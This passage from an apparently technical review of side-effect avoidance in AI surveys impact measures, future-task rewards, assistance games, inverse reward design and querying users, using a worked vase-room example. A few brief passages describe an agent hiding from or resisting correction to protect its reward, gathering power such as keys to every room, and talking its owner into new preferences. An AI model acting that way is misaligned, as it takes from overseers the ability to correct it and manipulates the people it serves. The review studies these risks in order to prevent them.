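|---|---|---|---|
| Others' expected reward | agents covered by the value functions | nothing, or the starting state | weighted sum, or the worst case |
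| Goals left open | agents and goals on a list | the starting state | total weight of lost goals |
| Effects on beliefs | the person who acts next | nothing, or the starting state | average over possible value functions |
| Counterfactual harm | the person whose utility is U | a default action | average loss, without subtracting gains |
| Causal harm | the person whose utility is u | a default utility and the listed alternatives | yes or no for each person |

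Adding losses across people requires a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents may earn rewards on very different scales, and as with auxiliary rewards, larger rewards affect the total more. In one of their examples, an agent that gives high weight to a gardener's feelings builds a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50 and forces a third agent to take a longer path.

Counterfactual harm also depends on whether the designer adds across people before or after calculating harm. Suppose a robot takes something worth 1 from one person and gives it to another who values it equally. If U is the sum of their utilities, the harm is zero. If the designer calculates each person's harm separately and then adds, it is 1. Beckers and colleagues also doubt that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, is always appropriate. That sum treats a 10% risk of death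 for each of ten people the same as certain death for one.

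## Deriving caution from tasks not yet known

A robot can have a reason to spare the vase even without an impact measure. Suppose that, with probability p, the owner of the vase room will later want the vase whole, and that a whole vase will then be worth 1, with no discount for the delay. Going straight across is worth 0.9 and going round is worth 0.81 + p, so an ordinary expected-utility agent goes round whenever p exceeds 0.09. The robot is careful only because it doesn't know what its owner will want next, and the calculation uses no baseline, deviation measure or penalty weight.

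### The value of deciding later

Now suppose the owner will certainly want either the whole vase, with probability p, or the shards, for a mosaic. Each is worth 1. The robot can break a whole vase on request but can't mend a broken one. If it goes round, it can satisfy either wish, for a total of 1.81. If it goes straight, it can supply only the shards, for an expected total of 0.9 + (1 − p). Going round is again better when p is above 0.09, so the robot spares the vase even if the owner is nine times as likely to want the shards.

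This works because the owner eventually says which one is wanted. If the owner never does, the robot has to leave behind either a vase or shards without knowing which is wanted. Going round and leaving the vase whole is then worth 0.81 + p, and the threshold rises to 0.545. For any p between the two thresholds, the robot spares the vase only because it expects to learn which one the owner wants.

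Economists call the extra value of deciding later "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* traces the idea to work in 1974 by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, and explains it with a forest that somebody can clear for farming now or later but can't restore. Let C be the later value of the crops and W the uncertain later value of the forest. Someone who will learn W before deciding can expect E[max(W, C)] in the later period, while someone who must decide now can expect only the larger of E[W] and C, which is never more and often less. In the mosaic example with p = 0.3, the corresponding values are 1 and 0.7, so the option is worth 0.3. The gain requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more by waiting.

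The gain can also be modest. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, reported in the OECD chapter, quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar inequality for an agent that refines its own values. If the agent discovers that an act combines two components of different value, it can choose the better one instead of accepting their average.

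Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, reasoned in the opposite direction, from choices to uncertainty. He considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. If they never prefer a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, and sometimes strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone, their choices can look like those of someone uncertain about their future tastes. An agent that gives up reward to keep states reachable behaves in much the same way, whatever its designer intended. But Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations of this kind can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. For example, a future task worth 2 with probability 0.1 influences the agent as much as a task worth 1 with probability 0.2.

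### Rewarding the agent for its next task

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turn uncertainty about the next task into a reward. They treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and begins in whatever state the first one leaves behind. Future task i has probability F(i) and pays 1 for reaching a goal state g_i. In state s, the agent receives, on top of its task reward,

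r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s),

where V_i(s) is the best attainable value for task i. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because Krakovna and colleagues read the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

Each V_i is the reachability of g_i. If all states are equally likely goals, the agent therefore receives β times the average reachability of all states. If the starting state is the only possible goal, the formula reduces to a reward for reversibility.

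In the vase room with γ = 0.9, average reachability is 0.884 in every state with a whole vase and 0.38 in Rb. The robot gains nothing by delaying, because the discounted weights D(s) add up to 1 however long the task takes. It goes around the vase if β is above about 0.2. If an obstacle blocks that route, it goes through the vase if β is below about 6.2.

Uncertainty about the next task also explains why relative reachability protects the second vase less than the first. If every state is an equally likely goal, every task specifies the condition of all the vases. Breaking the first vase makes half the tasks impossible, and further damage can only affect the other half. If each future task instead concerned one vase chosen at random from a hundred, each breakage would make another hundredth of the tasks impossible. The protection declines because of the choice of F, which a designer could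 change.

### The reference agent

A reward for future tasks, by itself, gives the agent a reason to take the diner's sushi, because some of those tasks require the sushi to be whole. In a two-state version where the sushi is either whole or eaten and γ = 0.9, Krakovna and colleagues' condition implies that the agent takes the sushi unless the future task is at least ten times as likely to require it eaten as whole.

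They therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy while the real agent works. After the same number of steps, the real agent is in state s and the reference agent is in s′. Both then set out for the goal of a future task. Whichever arrives first waits there, and the real agent gets its reward only once both have arrived. If they need N and N′ steps, the value of the task is

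V_i(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ].

In a deterministic world N and N′ are fixed numbers. Since γ is below 1, the larger exponent gives the smaller value, so

γ^max(N, N′) = min( γ^N, γ^N′ ) = min( V_i(s), V_i(s′) ).

Relative reachability counts the loss max(V_i(s′) − V_i(s), 0), and for any two numbers

min( V_i(s), V_i(s′) ) = V_i(s′) − max( V_i(s′) − V_i(s), 0 ).

The future-task reward is therefore the reference agent's value minus the relative reachability loss. The agent can't influence where the reference agent is at a given time, so the first term doesn't affect its choices and both measures give the same incentives. This also requires either that the agent can't choose when its task ends or that the baseline state doesn't change. In the vase room, the baseline state doesn't change. The average minimum there is 0.828 after going round the vase and 0.342 after breaking it. These values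 are below 0.884 by exactly the losses calculated earlier, 0.056 and 0.542.

Chance events break the equivalence. Suppose the real agent and the reference agent start from the same state, and each independently needs either one or three steps to reach the goal, with equal probability. Either agent alone has a value of 0.81, but waiting for the slower one lowers the value to 0.77. Under relative reachability, the loss here would be zero.

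Including a reference agent removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, but the need for one doesn't follow from uncertainty about the next task. An agent that merely didn't know its next task would benefit from being better placed for it than the reference agent, yet the minimum in the formula gives it no reward for that improvement. Uncertainty alone supports rewarding the agent for gaining options as well as keeping them, so the designer needs a separate reason to add the reference agent.

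### Results on five grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward on the sushi belt, a grid with a vase on the shortest path, the grid with the box and the corner, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. The Sokoban grids contain two or three boxes and an equal number of coins. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each coin, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so completing the task is itself irreversible.

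The exact agents stored their values in a table. The approximate ones used a small neural network that estimates how reachable a goal is from a given state. The figures are average numbers of interferences (sushi) or side effects (the other grids) per episode:

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
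| Future tasks, exact, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, exact, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, approximate, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent lost its added reward as soon as it took a coin, so it then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent went around them because some future tasks involve moving boxes. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The approximate method could run on that grid, but it failed to prevent about a third of the side effects. It sometimes broke even the single vase that the exact method always spared.

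In one respect this is better evidence than the comparison of nine combinations, because Krakovna and colleagues didn't use a hidden score to choose the weights. They took the highest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for the approximate agents. A designer could apply the same rule without knowing what the side effects are.

### Robots that expect another job

Roboticists arrived at nearly the same formula while trying to save time. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives one task at a time. If it clears the dining table by moving a plate to the desk, it finishes quickly but makes the desk less useful and the plate harder to wash later. They have the robot choose the end state s that minimises

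cost of reaching s + Σ_τ P(τ) · cost of task τ from s,

where P(τ) is the probability that τ comes next. In a simulated world of blocks, this reduced total costs by 5%. If the robot could also rearrange the blocks before its first task, the saving was 11%.

*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) adds up the expected time of the next task for every robot that shares a space. In a simulated restaurant with a cook, a cleaner and a server, planning with this total reduced task time by 20.5% compared with planning each task alone, and by 6.7% compared with robots that considered only their own next task. A cleaner with no task of its own cut the average time of the cook's and server's tasks from 507 to 263 seconds by washing dishes.

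Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for what it could do next, while Alamdari and colleagues reward it for what others can do. When γ = 1, the two formulas have the same form because D(s) is zero until the task ends.

Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the idle cleaner is interfering, since it departs from doing nothing when no task requires it to. Its help is still welcome, because the planner knows which tasks the others are likely to get. The agent that takes the diner's sushi follows the same reasoning but uses a much worse forecast, which treats an uneaten dish as no less likely a goal than any other state. A reference agent guards against bad forecasts but also removes the reward for useful preparation.

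### Writing rewards as a repeated game

The unknown next task may be the same job with a corrected reward rather than a new job. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues describe this as an iterated game between designer and agent, and they want the agent to keep its regret low over all the rounds. Regret is how much less the agent achieves than it would have with the correct reward from the start.

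Suppose the correct reward in the vase room gives 1 for crossing, discounted as before, plus 1 at the end of each round if the vase is whole. The most a robot can get is 1.81 per round. In the first round, the designer forgets to include the vase in the reward. A robot that goes straight breaks the vase and gets 0.9, and it can't get more than that in any later round, even after the designer corrects the reward. Its regret grows by 0.91 each round and reaches 9.1 after ten rounds. A robot that stands still throughout the first round has a total regret of 0.81, and one that goes round the vase has none.

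### When the true objective arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this precise with an assistance game, in which a person knows the true reward function and an assistant has only a prior (a probability distribution) over the possible reward functions. The person announces the complete reward function at a random time t. The assistant can learn nothing about the function before then, and afterwards follows the best policy for it. For example, a taxi driver between customers waits where it is easy to reach a range of likely passengers.

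The open question is how the assistant should act before the announcement. Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s over the prior, and V̄(s) the average over the prior of the best attainable value from s. The assistant's expected total is

E[ Σ_{i<t} γ^i · R̄(s_i) + γ^t · V̄(s_t) ].

In the proof, the assistant's choices before the announcement can't depend on the true reward, so only the average reward matters. After the announcement, it can adapt to the reward it heard, so the second term averages the best results for each reward. Turner and colleagues write this term using POWER, the average attainable value, rescaled and excluding the current step. If the prior gives all states the same average reward, the first term is the same for every policy and the assistant should only preserve its options. If the announcement never comes, the second term vanishes and the assistant should simply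 maximise R̄.

In general, problems with hidden information are very hard to compute. But if the announcement has the same probability q at every step, the assistant needs no memory. Its best policy is then the best policy of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward

(1 − q) · R̄(s) + q · V̄(s)

and discount factor (1 − q)γ. Turner found the smaller discount factor surprising. It reflects the chance, at each step, that the period of ignorance is over. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward without a reference agent is approximately the special case in which the true reward pays for reaching one state, with every state equally likely.

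The mosaic shows how much depends on q. Suppose the owner wants the whole vase with probability 0.3 and the shards with probability 0.7, each worth 1 per step, and that breaking the vase takes one step. With γ = 0.9, V̄ is 9.3 for the whole vase and 7 for the shards, while R̄ is 0.3 and 0.7. The robot leaves the vase whole if

0.3 × (1 − q) + 9.3q > 0.7 × (1 − q) + 7q,

that is, if q is above about 0.15. So the robot is careful if it expects to hear from the owner within about seven steps on average, and otherwise breaks the vase at once. At γ = 0.99 it is willing to wait about 74 steps.

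### A penalty in form only

Turner and colleagues also rewrite the solution to look like a penalised objective. With s′ as the state that some baseline policy would have reached by the same time, the assistant can maximise

R̄(s) − q/(1 − q) · ( E[V̄(s′)] − V̄(s) ).

The task reward now stands in for the average reward R̄, and the penalty's weight is the odds of a correction at the next step. If the designer expects to correct the agent after ten steps on average, the weight is 1/9. This gives meaning to a weight that designers otherwise choose by trial and error.

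But the baseline doesn't affect the assistant's behaviour here, because the assistant can't influence s′. The formula also contains no absolute value and no max(…, 0), so a gain for one possible goal can offset a loss for another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing impact measure from the game. The derivation supports keeping options open, but it doesn't show which baseline to use or whether to count only losses or all changes.

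### Scoring agents after a correction

Turner and colleagues tested whether the game captures what people mean by side effects by scoring agents as if a correction came at step 10. An agent's score is its discounted true reward up to that point plus the most it could still get afterwards. They compared an AUP agent with one that maximised only the task reward, using the earlier grids with the crate and the pacing person.

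| True reward | Crate: AUP's advantage | Person: AUP's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions | ahead in 78%, median 10.27 | ahead in 49%, median −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The last two rows show why caution is worthwhile. Sparing the crate gains a great deal if the crate matters and loses almost nothing if the designer wants it in the corner. But the random rewards are an easy test, because Turner and colleagues drew them from the same uniform distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards. Even so, AUP did no better than chance in the grid with the person, and they could not explain why that grid differed. Bumping into someone apparently makes few randomly chosen goals unreachable, although people would mind it far more than a misplaced crate.

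Removing the absolute value from the penalty did not change the agent's behaviour in either grid, so these experiments can't show whether an agent should also be penalised for gains in ability.

### Who corrects the agent, and from which prior

The game assumes that the time of the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. In practice an agent might delay it by hiding or moving out of reach. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it. The formula also rewards the robot for collecting the keys to every room, since keys help with many goals. Within the game, the assistant has no reason to avoid the announcement, because hearing the true reward can never lower its expected total. The danger that an agent will resist correction arises if it treats its written reward as settled and a correction as a threat to that reward.

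A second assumption is that the announcement is complete and true. Once it arrives, the assistant has no uncertainty left, so it has no reason to keep its options open. If the owner announces that the vase matters but forgets the lamp, the assistant will knock over the lamp to save a step. In practice, each corrected reward may also be incomplete, so the assistant should expect further corrections and stay careful. On this account, a value learner avoids impact while it is still learning what matters and stops once it is certain, even if it is wrong.

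How careful the agent is, and about what, depends on its prior, as with any value learner. Expecting an early correction doesn't help if the prior leaves out vases. Evidence about people can narrow a uniform prior, and the agent then protects fewer things, but more firmly.

The wishes that the prior describes must also be ones the agent can't change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that AI systems unsure of what people want preserve people's options, but adds that a system's actions can influence people's beliefs and preferences as well as the world. In the vase room, a robot that breaks the vase and then talks its owner into wanting a mosaic gets 1.9, while a robot that goes around the vase gets 1.81.

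## Learning from people which changes matter

An agent that keeps its options open is careful about the things people may want according to its prior, so its designers need evidence of what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human preferences in a standard assistance game. The robot can learn from that behaviour without watching it happen, because people have usually arranged a room before the robot enters it, somebody wrote the robot's task reward, and people can answer questions.

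### A room that people already use

If a vase stands whole in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this observation into an algorithm. It infers the reward of a person, Alice, from the single state s_0 in which the robot starts:

1. The designer describes each state by features f(s), such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is θ · f(s), where the weights θ are unknown.
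2. For any θ, a model of Alice gives the probability of each action as π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a). She nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest, and chooses almost at random between actions of similar value.
3. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts, T steps long, that end in s_0. The total is p(s_0 | θ).
4. It adjusts θ to make s_0 more probable, starting from a prior that favours small weights. In a deterministic world, the adjustment for each past is the sum of its features minus the sum expected under the current θ. Pasts that end with a whole vase contain fewer broken vases than an indifferent Alice would have caused, so the weight on broken vases falls.
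5. The robot maximises Alice's inferred reward plus λ times the task reward.

Suppose the owner of the vase room loses 1 for every step of a crossing. Under this model, an owner who doesn't care about the vase goes round it with probability 0.27, and one who counts a broken vase as a loss of 3 does so with probability 0.88. If both kinds of owner are equally likely at first and the vase is whole after one crossing, the probability that the owner cares about it is 77%. If it is still whole after three crossings, each a separate choice, the probability is 97%. But if the vase stands where nobody walks, both kinds of owner leave it whole, so the robot can't learn from its condition whether the owner cares.

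Shah and colleagues compared this method with the task reward alone, a penalty on changed features, and undiscounted relative reachability:

| Test | Task reward only | Changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train on the path | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples to pick, no reward written | fail | fail | fail | pass |
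| Train needs a battery, and the reward includes this | pass | only at low weights | only at low weights | pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits this | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The battery tests show the method's advantage over an impact measure. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. But the algorithm also infers that Alice wants the train to run, because one of her two batteries is already gone and the train is still running. The robot therefore replaces the battery even when nobody has told it to. The algorithm also infers that she dislikes batteries, since that would explain the missing one equally well. In the apple test, the robot starts picking apples because two are already in a basket. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out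 an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

The robot broke the distant vase because it knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there passed the vase. When the algorithm instead treated every starting state as equally likely, some possible routes passed the vase, and the robot left it intact. The results also depend on T, the assumed length of the past. If T is too short, Alice's few actions could have served many goals. With too long a T, the robot still learns what to leave alone but underestimates how much she wants other things done, because collecting only two apples in a hundred steps would suggest that she had little interest in apples.

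The condition of some things people value doesn't result from anyone's choices. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action, so the algorithm would not infer that people want it. Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments, because it relies on the starting state. The toy train example is some evidence against this, because the inferred reward gave no weight to the train's position, whereas the penalty on changed features made the robot break the train at once to keep it in place. The method may have more trouble with a dish that a diner hasn't eaten yet, because it could infer that the diner wants to keep the dish.

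Unlike relative reachability, the method needs a list of features, a model of how people choose, and a guess at how long they have been in the environment. The original algorithm also needs an accurate model of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the handwritten features with learned ones and trained a model to simulate human actions backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state of the robot performing it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also offers a more direct interpretation, which treats the state itself as people's choice from all the states they could have left behind.

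### The written reward as evidence

A designer's reward function is also a product of human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as an observation about the true objective, made in a particular setting. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good results, by the designer's own standards, in the training environment. Let w be the weights of the true reward, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the expected feature totals when a robot follows w̃ in training. Then

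P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ · w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Here κ measures how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of these rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

Suppose the designer of the vase room wrote a reward that ignores the vase, but could have written one that makes the robot go round it. If the training room had no vase, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so the omission is no evidence of whether the vase matters. If the training room did have a vase, a designer who cared about it (c = 1) would have got 0 from the written reward and 0.81 from the other. A designer who didn't care would have got 0.9 and 0.81. With κ = 5, the designer who doesn't care is about 36 times as likely to leave out the vase as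 the one who does.

In a new room, then, the robot may be completely unsure about the vase. Maximising the average over its candidate rewards would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path with the best worst case:

max over paths ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) is the feature total along the path and the minimum runs over rewards sampled from the posterior.

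This rule can give different results for two features that contain the same information, depending on which state the designer codes as 0. Suppose the weight on the vase feature could be +1 or −1. If the feature is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, going straight is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at worst and going round is worth 0.81, so the robot goes round. If the feature is instead 1 when the vase is whole, going straight is worth 0.9 and going round is worth 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 at worst, so the robot breaks the vase.

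Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. If that point is the initial state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. They got better results by using the average features seen in training. The reference point serves much the same purpose as a baseline in an impact measure, so this method still has the problem of choosing one.

They tested the method in a grid world where the training maps contained only dirt, grass and a target. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava when that was quicker. The cautious robot generally avoided it, even when the designer had no feature for lava and the robot saw each square only as 50 raw numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types, because it could label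 lava as the target.

Unlike an impact measure, this method lets the robot make large changes that the designer had in mind. If breaking eggs was part of the training task, the written reward is evidence that broken eggs are acceptable, so they need no penalty. However, the method needs features, candidate rewards, a model of the designer's mistakes and a record of the training environment. It also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to fixing this.

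Krakovna and colleagues object that the method doesn't prevent side effects when the reward is already wrong in the training environment. The factor of 36 shows how serious this problem can be, since a designer who overlooks a vase in the training room makes the robot more confident that vases don't matter. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents an approach that may reduce the danger. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the approach combines them as evidence about one true reward. An oversight in one environment then has less effect if the designer got the others right.

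### Asking before changing anything

A robot that can ask its user doesn't have to read so much into an omission. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into those the robot knows it may change ("free"), those it knows it must not change ("locked") and those it hasn't been told about ("unknown"). Until the user says otherwise, the robot treats unknown features as locked. Its best safe policy maximises

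Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed,

where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and slower ones involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The algorithm finds the best policy when all unknown features are free to change, then locks features that this policy changes and plans again, until it finds nothing new. No best policy changes a third box or another door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

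If the robot may ask about only k features, it picks the set that minimises its worst regret. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best safe policy after asking about set Q, when C is the set of features the user would allow it to change. The maximum regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ],

where Q′ is any other set of k features. This is the most the robot could lose by having asked the wrong questions.

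For example, suppose k = 2 and the robot has four routes:

| Route | Value |
|---|---|
| across rugs 1 and 2 | 10 |
| across rug 1 only | 9 |
| across rug 3 only | 9 |
| long detour, no rugs | 2 |

If the robot asks about rugs 1 and 3, its worst regret is 1, which occurs when the user would have allowed rugs 1 and 2. If it asks instead about rugs 1 and 2, the two on the fastest route, it can lose 7. This happens when the user forbids both but would have allowed rug 3, and the robot takes the detour. A greedy method that starts from the fastest route asks about rugs 1 and 2.

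In 1,500 random 6-by-6 grids with ten carpets each, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm always found a set of questions with the lowest maximum regret. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when many carpets were relevant. The follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the robot starts without a policy it knows is safe. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

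This approach needs no penalty weight, and the robot may not make a forbidden change however large the task reward. A user can also allow a change on the condition that the robot reverses it. Zhang and colleagues consider doors that the robot may open if it closes them by the end. Under that condition, the shopper in the open-door example has to close the door, which the stepwise baseline could not require. But the protection covers only listed features, and the user has to be available to answer questions. The basic version also treats answers as unrelated, so the robot can't use permission to dirty one carpet to infer whether it may dirty another.

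*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that no action has harmful side effects until feedback shows otherwise. The robot learns a penalty for each action: 0 for no side effects, 5 for mild ones, such as breaking a vase on a carpet, and 10 for severe ones, such as breaking a vase on a hard floor. People can approve actions, correct them, rank them or demonstrate better ones, and the robot can also learn from where they look. It groups similar states and asks more questions where its predictions were wrong. It chooses a form of feedback by how informative it has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to give it.

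The learned penalty applies to similar states the robot hasn't asked about, so each answer covers more states than in Zhang and colleagues' basic scheme, but mistakes spread to those states too. If the robot asks someone to rank two actions and both are harmful, the method picks one at random and labels it acceptable. The method also treats everything as harmless at first, so the robot is least careful in the situations it has learned least about.

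### Weights for an impact measure

One compromise is to keep the impact measure and learn from people only how much each part of it should count. The value-difference formula already has a weight w_i for each state or auxiliary reward, but relative reachability and attainable utility set all the weights equal. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an agent could learn the weights on states from human feedback. In 2020 they suggested learning the distribution over future tasks in the same way.

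Learning the weights from feedback could change what the robot does in the vase room. In the version where an obstacle blocks the way round, breaking the vase makes only the starting state L unreachable. With undiscounted reachability and a penalty applied once, on arrival, crossing is worth 0.9 − β · w_L. With equal weights, w_L is 0.2, so at β = 2 the robot crosses, because 0.9 − 0.4 is positive. If feedback shows that the vase is an heirloom and raises w_L to 0.9, the robot stays where it is. In the open room, breaking the vase makes three states with total weight W unreachable, and the robot goes round if β is above 0.09/W. If feedback shows that the owner doesn't mind and W drops from 0.6 to 0.03, the robot at β = 2 switches to the short way.

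Lindner and colleagues show what can go wrong without such weights. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized by the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces a tonne of toxic waste and another, equally productive, produces three tonnes of oxygen. At any penalty weight that lets the plant run, the AI chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Weights of 10 per tonne for the toxin and 0 for oxygen would reverse the choice. But a zero weight only permits a change, so if the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, it would still need a reward for doing so.

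Learning the weights requires feedback, but if all weights start out equal and change only with evidence, a state nobody has mentioned still has some weight. Krakovna and colleagues similarly propose using the side-effect reward as a prior for a learned reward, which would reduce the human input needed. They doubt that an agent would reliably learn to avoid side effects in general from human oversight alone, since this depends on whether it gets feedback in varied enough situations. If the weights always add up to 1, raising the heirloom's weight to 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for everything else, so the designer must also raise β or the other objects lose protection.

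Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of simply subtracting it from the reward. The agent would ask for feedback when the penalty is high, and people would decide whether the change is acceptable. This would help most when a large task reward conflicts with a large penalty, because a fixed penalty weight is least trustworthy in those cases.

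### Feedback for language-model agents and robots

Recent experiments with agents built on language models support giving them specific information about the harm they do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours which can damage the work of a team that isn't present. An explicit penalty for such harm made cooperation safer, but partly by reducing cooperation itself. Automatic reports of errors further down the line worked better:

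| Feedback | Harmful favours | Favours granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| All recently edited files, if anything broke | 25.5% | 82.5% |
| The exact code that broke something | 20.7% | 87% |

The agents kept helping but chose safer ways to do it. These reports come from software tests, so they cover only the kinds of damage that somebody wrote a test for.

The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that training robots on people's preferences between whole sequences of behaviour has substantially reduced collisions, and that it makes unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. Zhang and colleagues' locked features do rule them out, but only in settings small enough for somebody to list the features.

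People's preferences can also guide an agent after something has gone wrong. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) collected 1,130 judgments about which repair plans people preferred, and found that the importance of a plan's attributes varied with the situation. On a benchmark of 50 scenarios, ordinary agents produced slow and unsafe fixes, and human evaluators rated agents guided by these preferences substantially better. Some of the damage could not be repaired, so the agent could only limit the consequences.

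## Whether impact can be defined without human values

A robot that learns from people needs their arrangements, their written rewards or their answers. A value-free definition of impact would use no information about what people want. It would give the same number for breaking a vase whether the owner loved the vase or hated it. The argument that such a definition could still prevent the worst outcomes has two premises and a conclusion:

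1. A disaster changes many things that almost any goal depends on.
2. A broad enough set of variables or goals registers those changes.
3. A designer can therefore penalise disasters without knowing what people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein rely on both premises when they use billions of varied quantities to constrain an agent. The quantities can be loosely defined because their number is meant to make up for it. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the agent could still compare how likely each signal is with and without its own activity.

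The argument covers only disasters, and nobody expects a value-free measure to distinguish an heirloom from an ordinary object. In her 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna said that many catastrophic outcomes could be seen as side effects. Her example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because its goal includes nothing else. She described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", since its aim is to find a general rule instead of all human values.

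### What behaviour can't reveal

One reason to want a value-free definition is a theorem about the limits of value learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer can learn at most the policy π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces exactly this policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

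Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and show that it doesn't help. Suppose the owner of the vase room always walks round the vase. Four explanations fit:

- The owner wants the vase whole and plans fairly well, with some human biases.
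- The owner wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- The owner gets a reward for doing whatever they happen to do in each state, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The owner wants the vase broken and plans so perversely that they always protect it.

The explanations from habit and from immediate reward are about as short as possible, since they add almost nothing to a description of the policy. The perverse owner takes about as many symbols to describe as the sensible one, because the only change is to reverse the signs of the reward and the planner, which cancel out. A robot that accepted the perverse explanation would try to help by breaking the vase. Watching the owner in more rooms wouldn't correct the robot, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

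Part of this result, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones, is a conjecture. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing to how intricate human biases are. For example, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay for goods, and the shift seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

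Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planning that no observation can supply. One example is the rule that Shah and colleagues' robot used to interpret a room, that people usually choose much better actions over worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a few may be enough.

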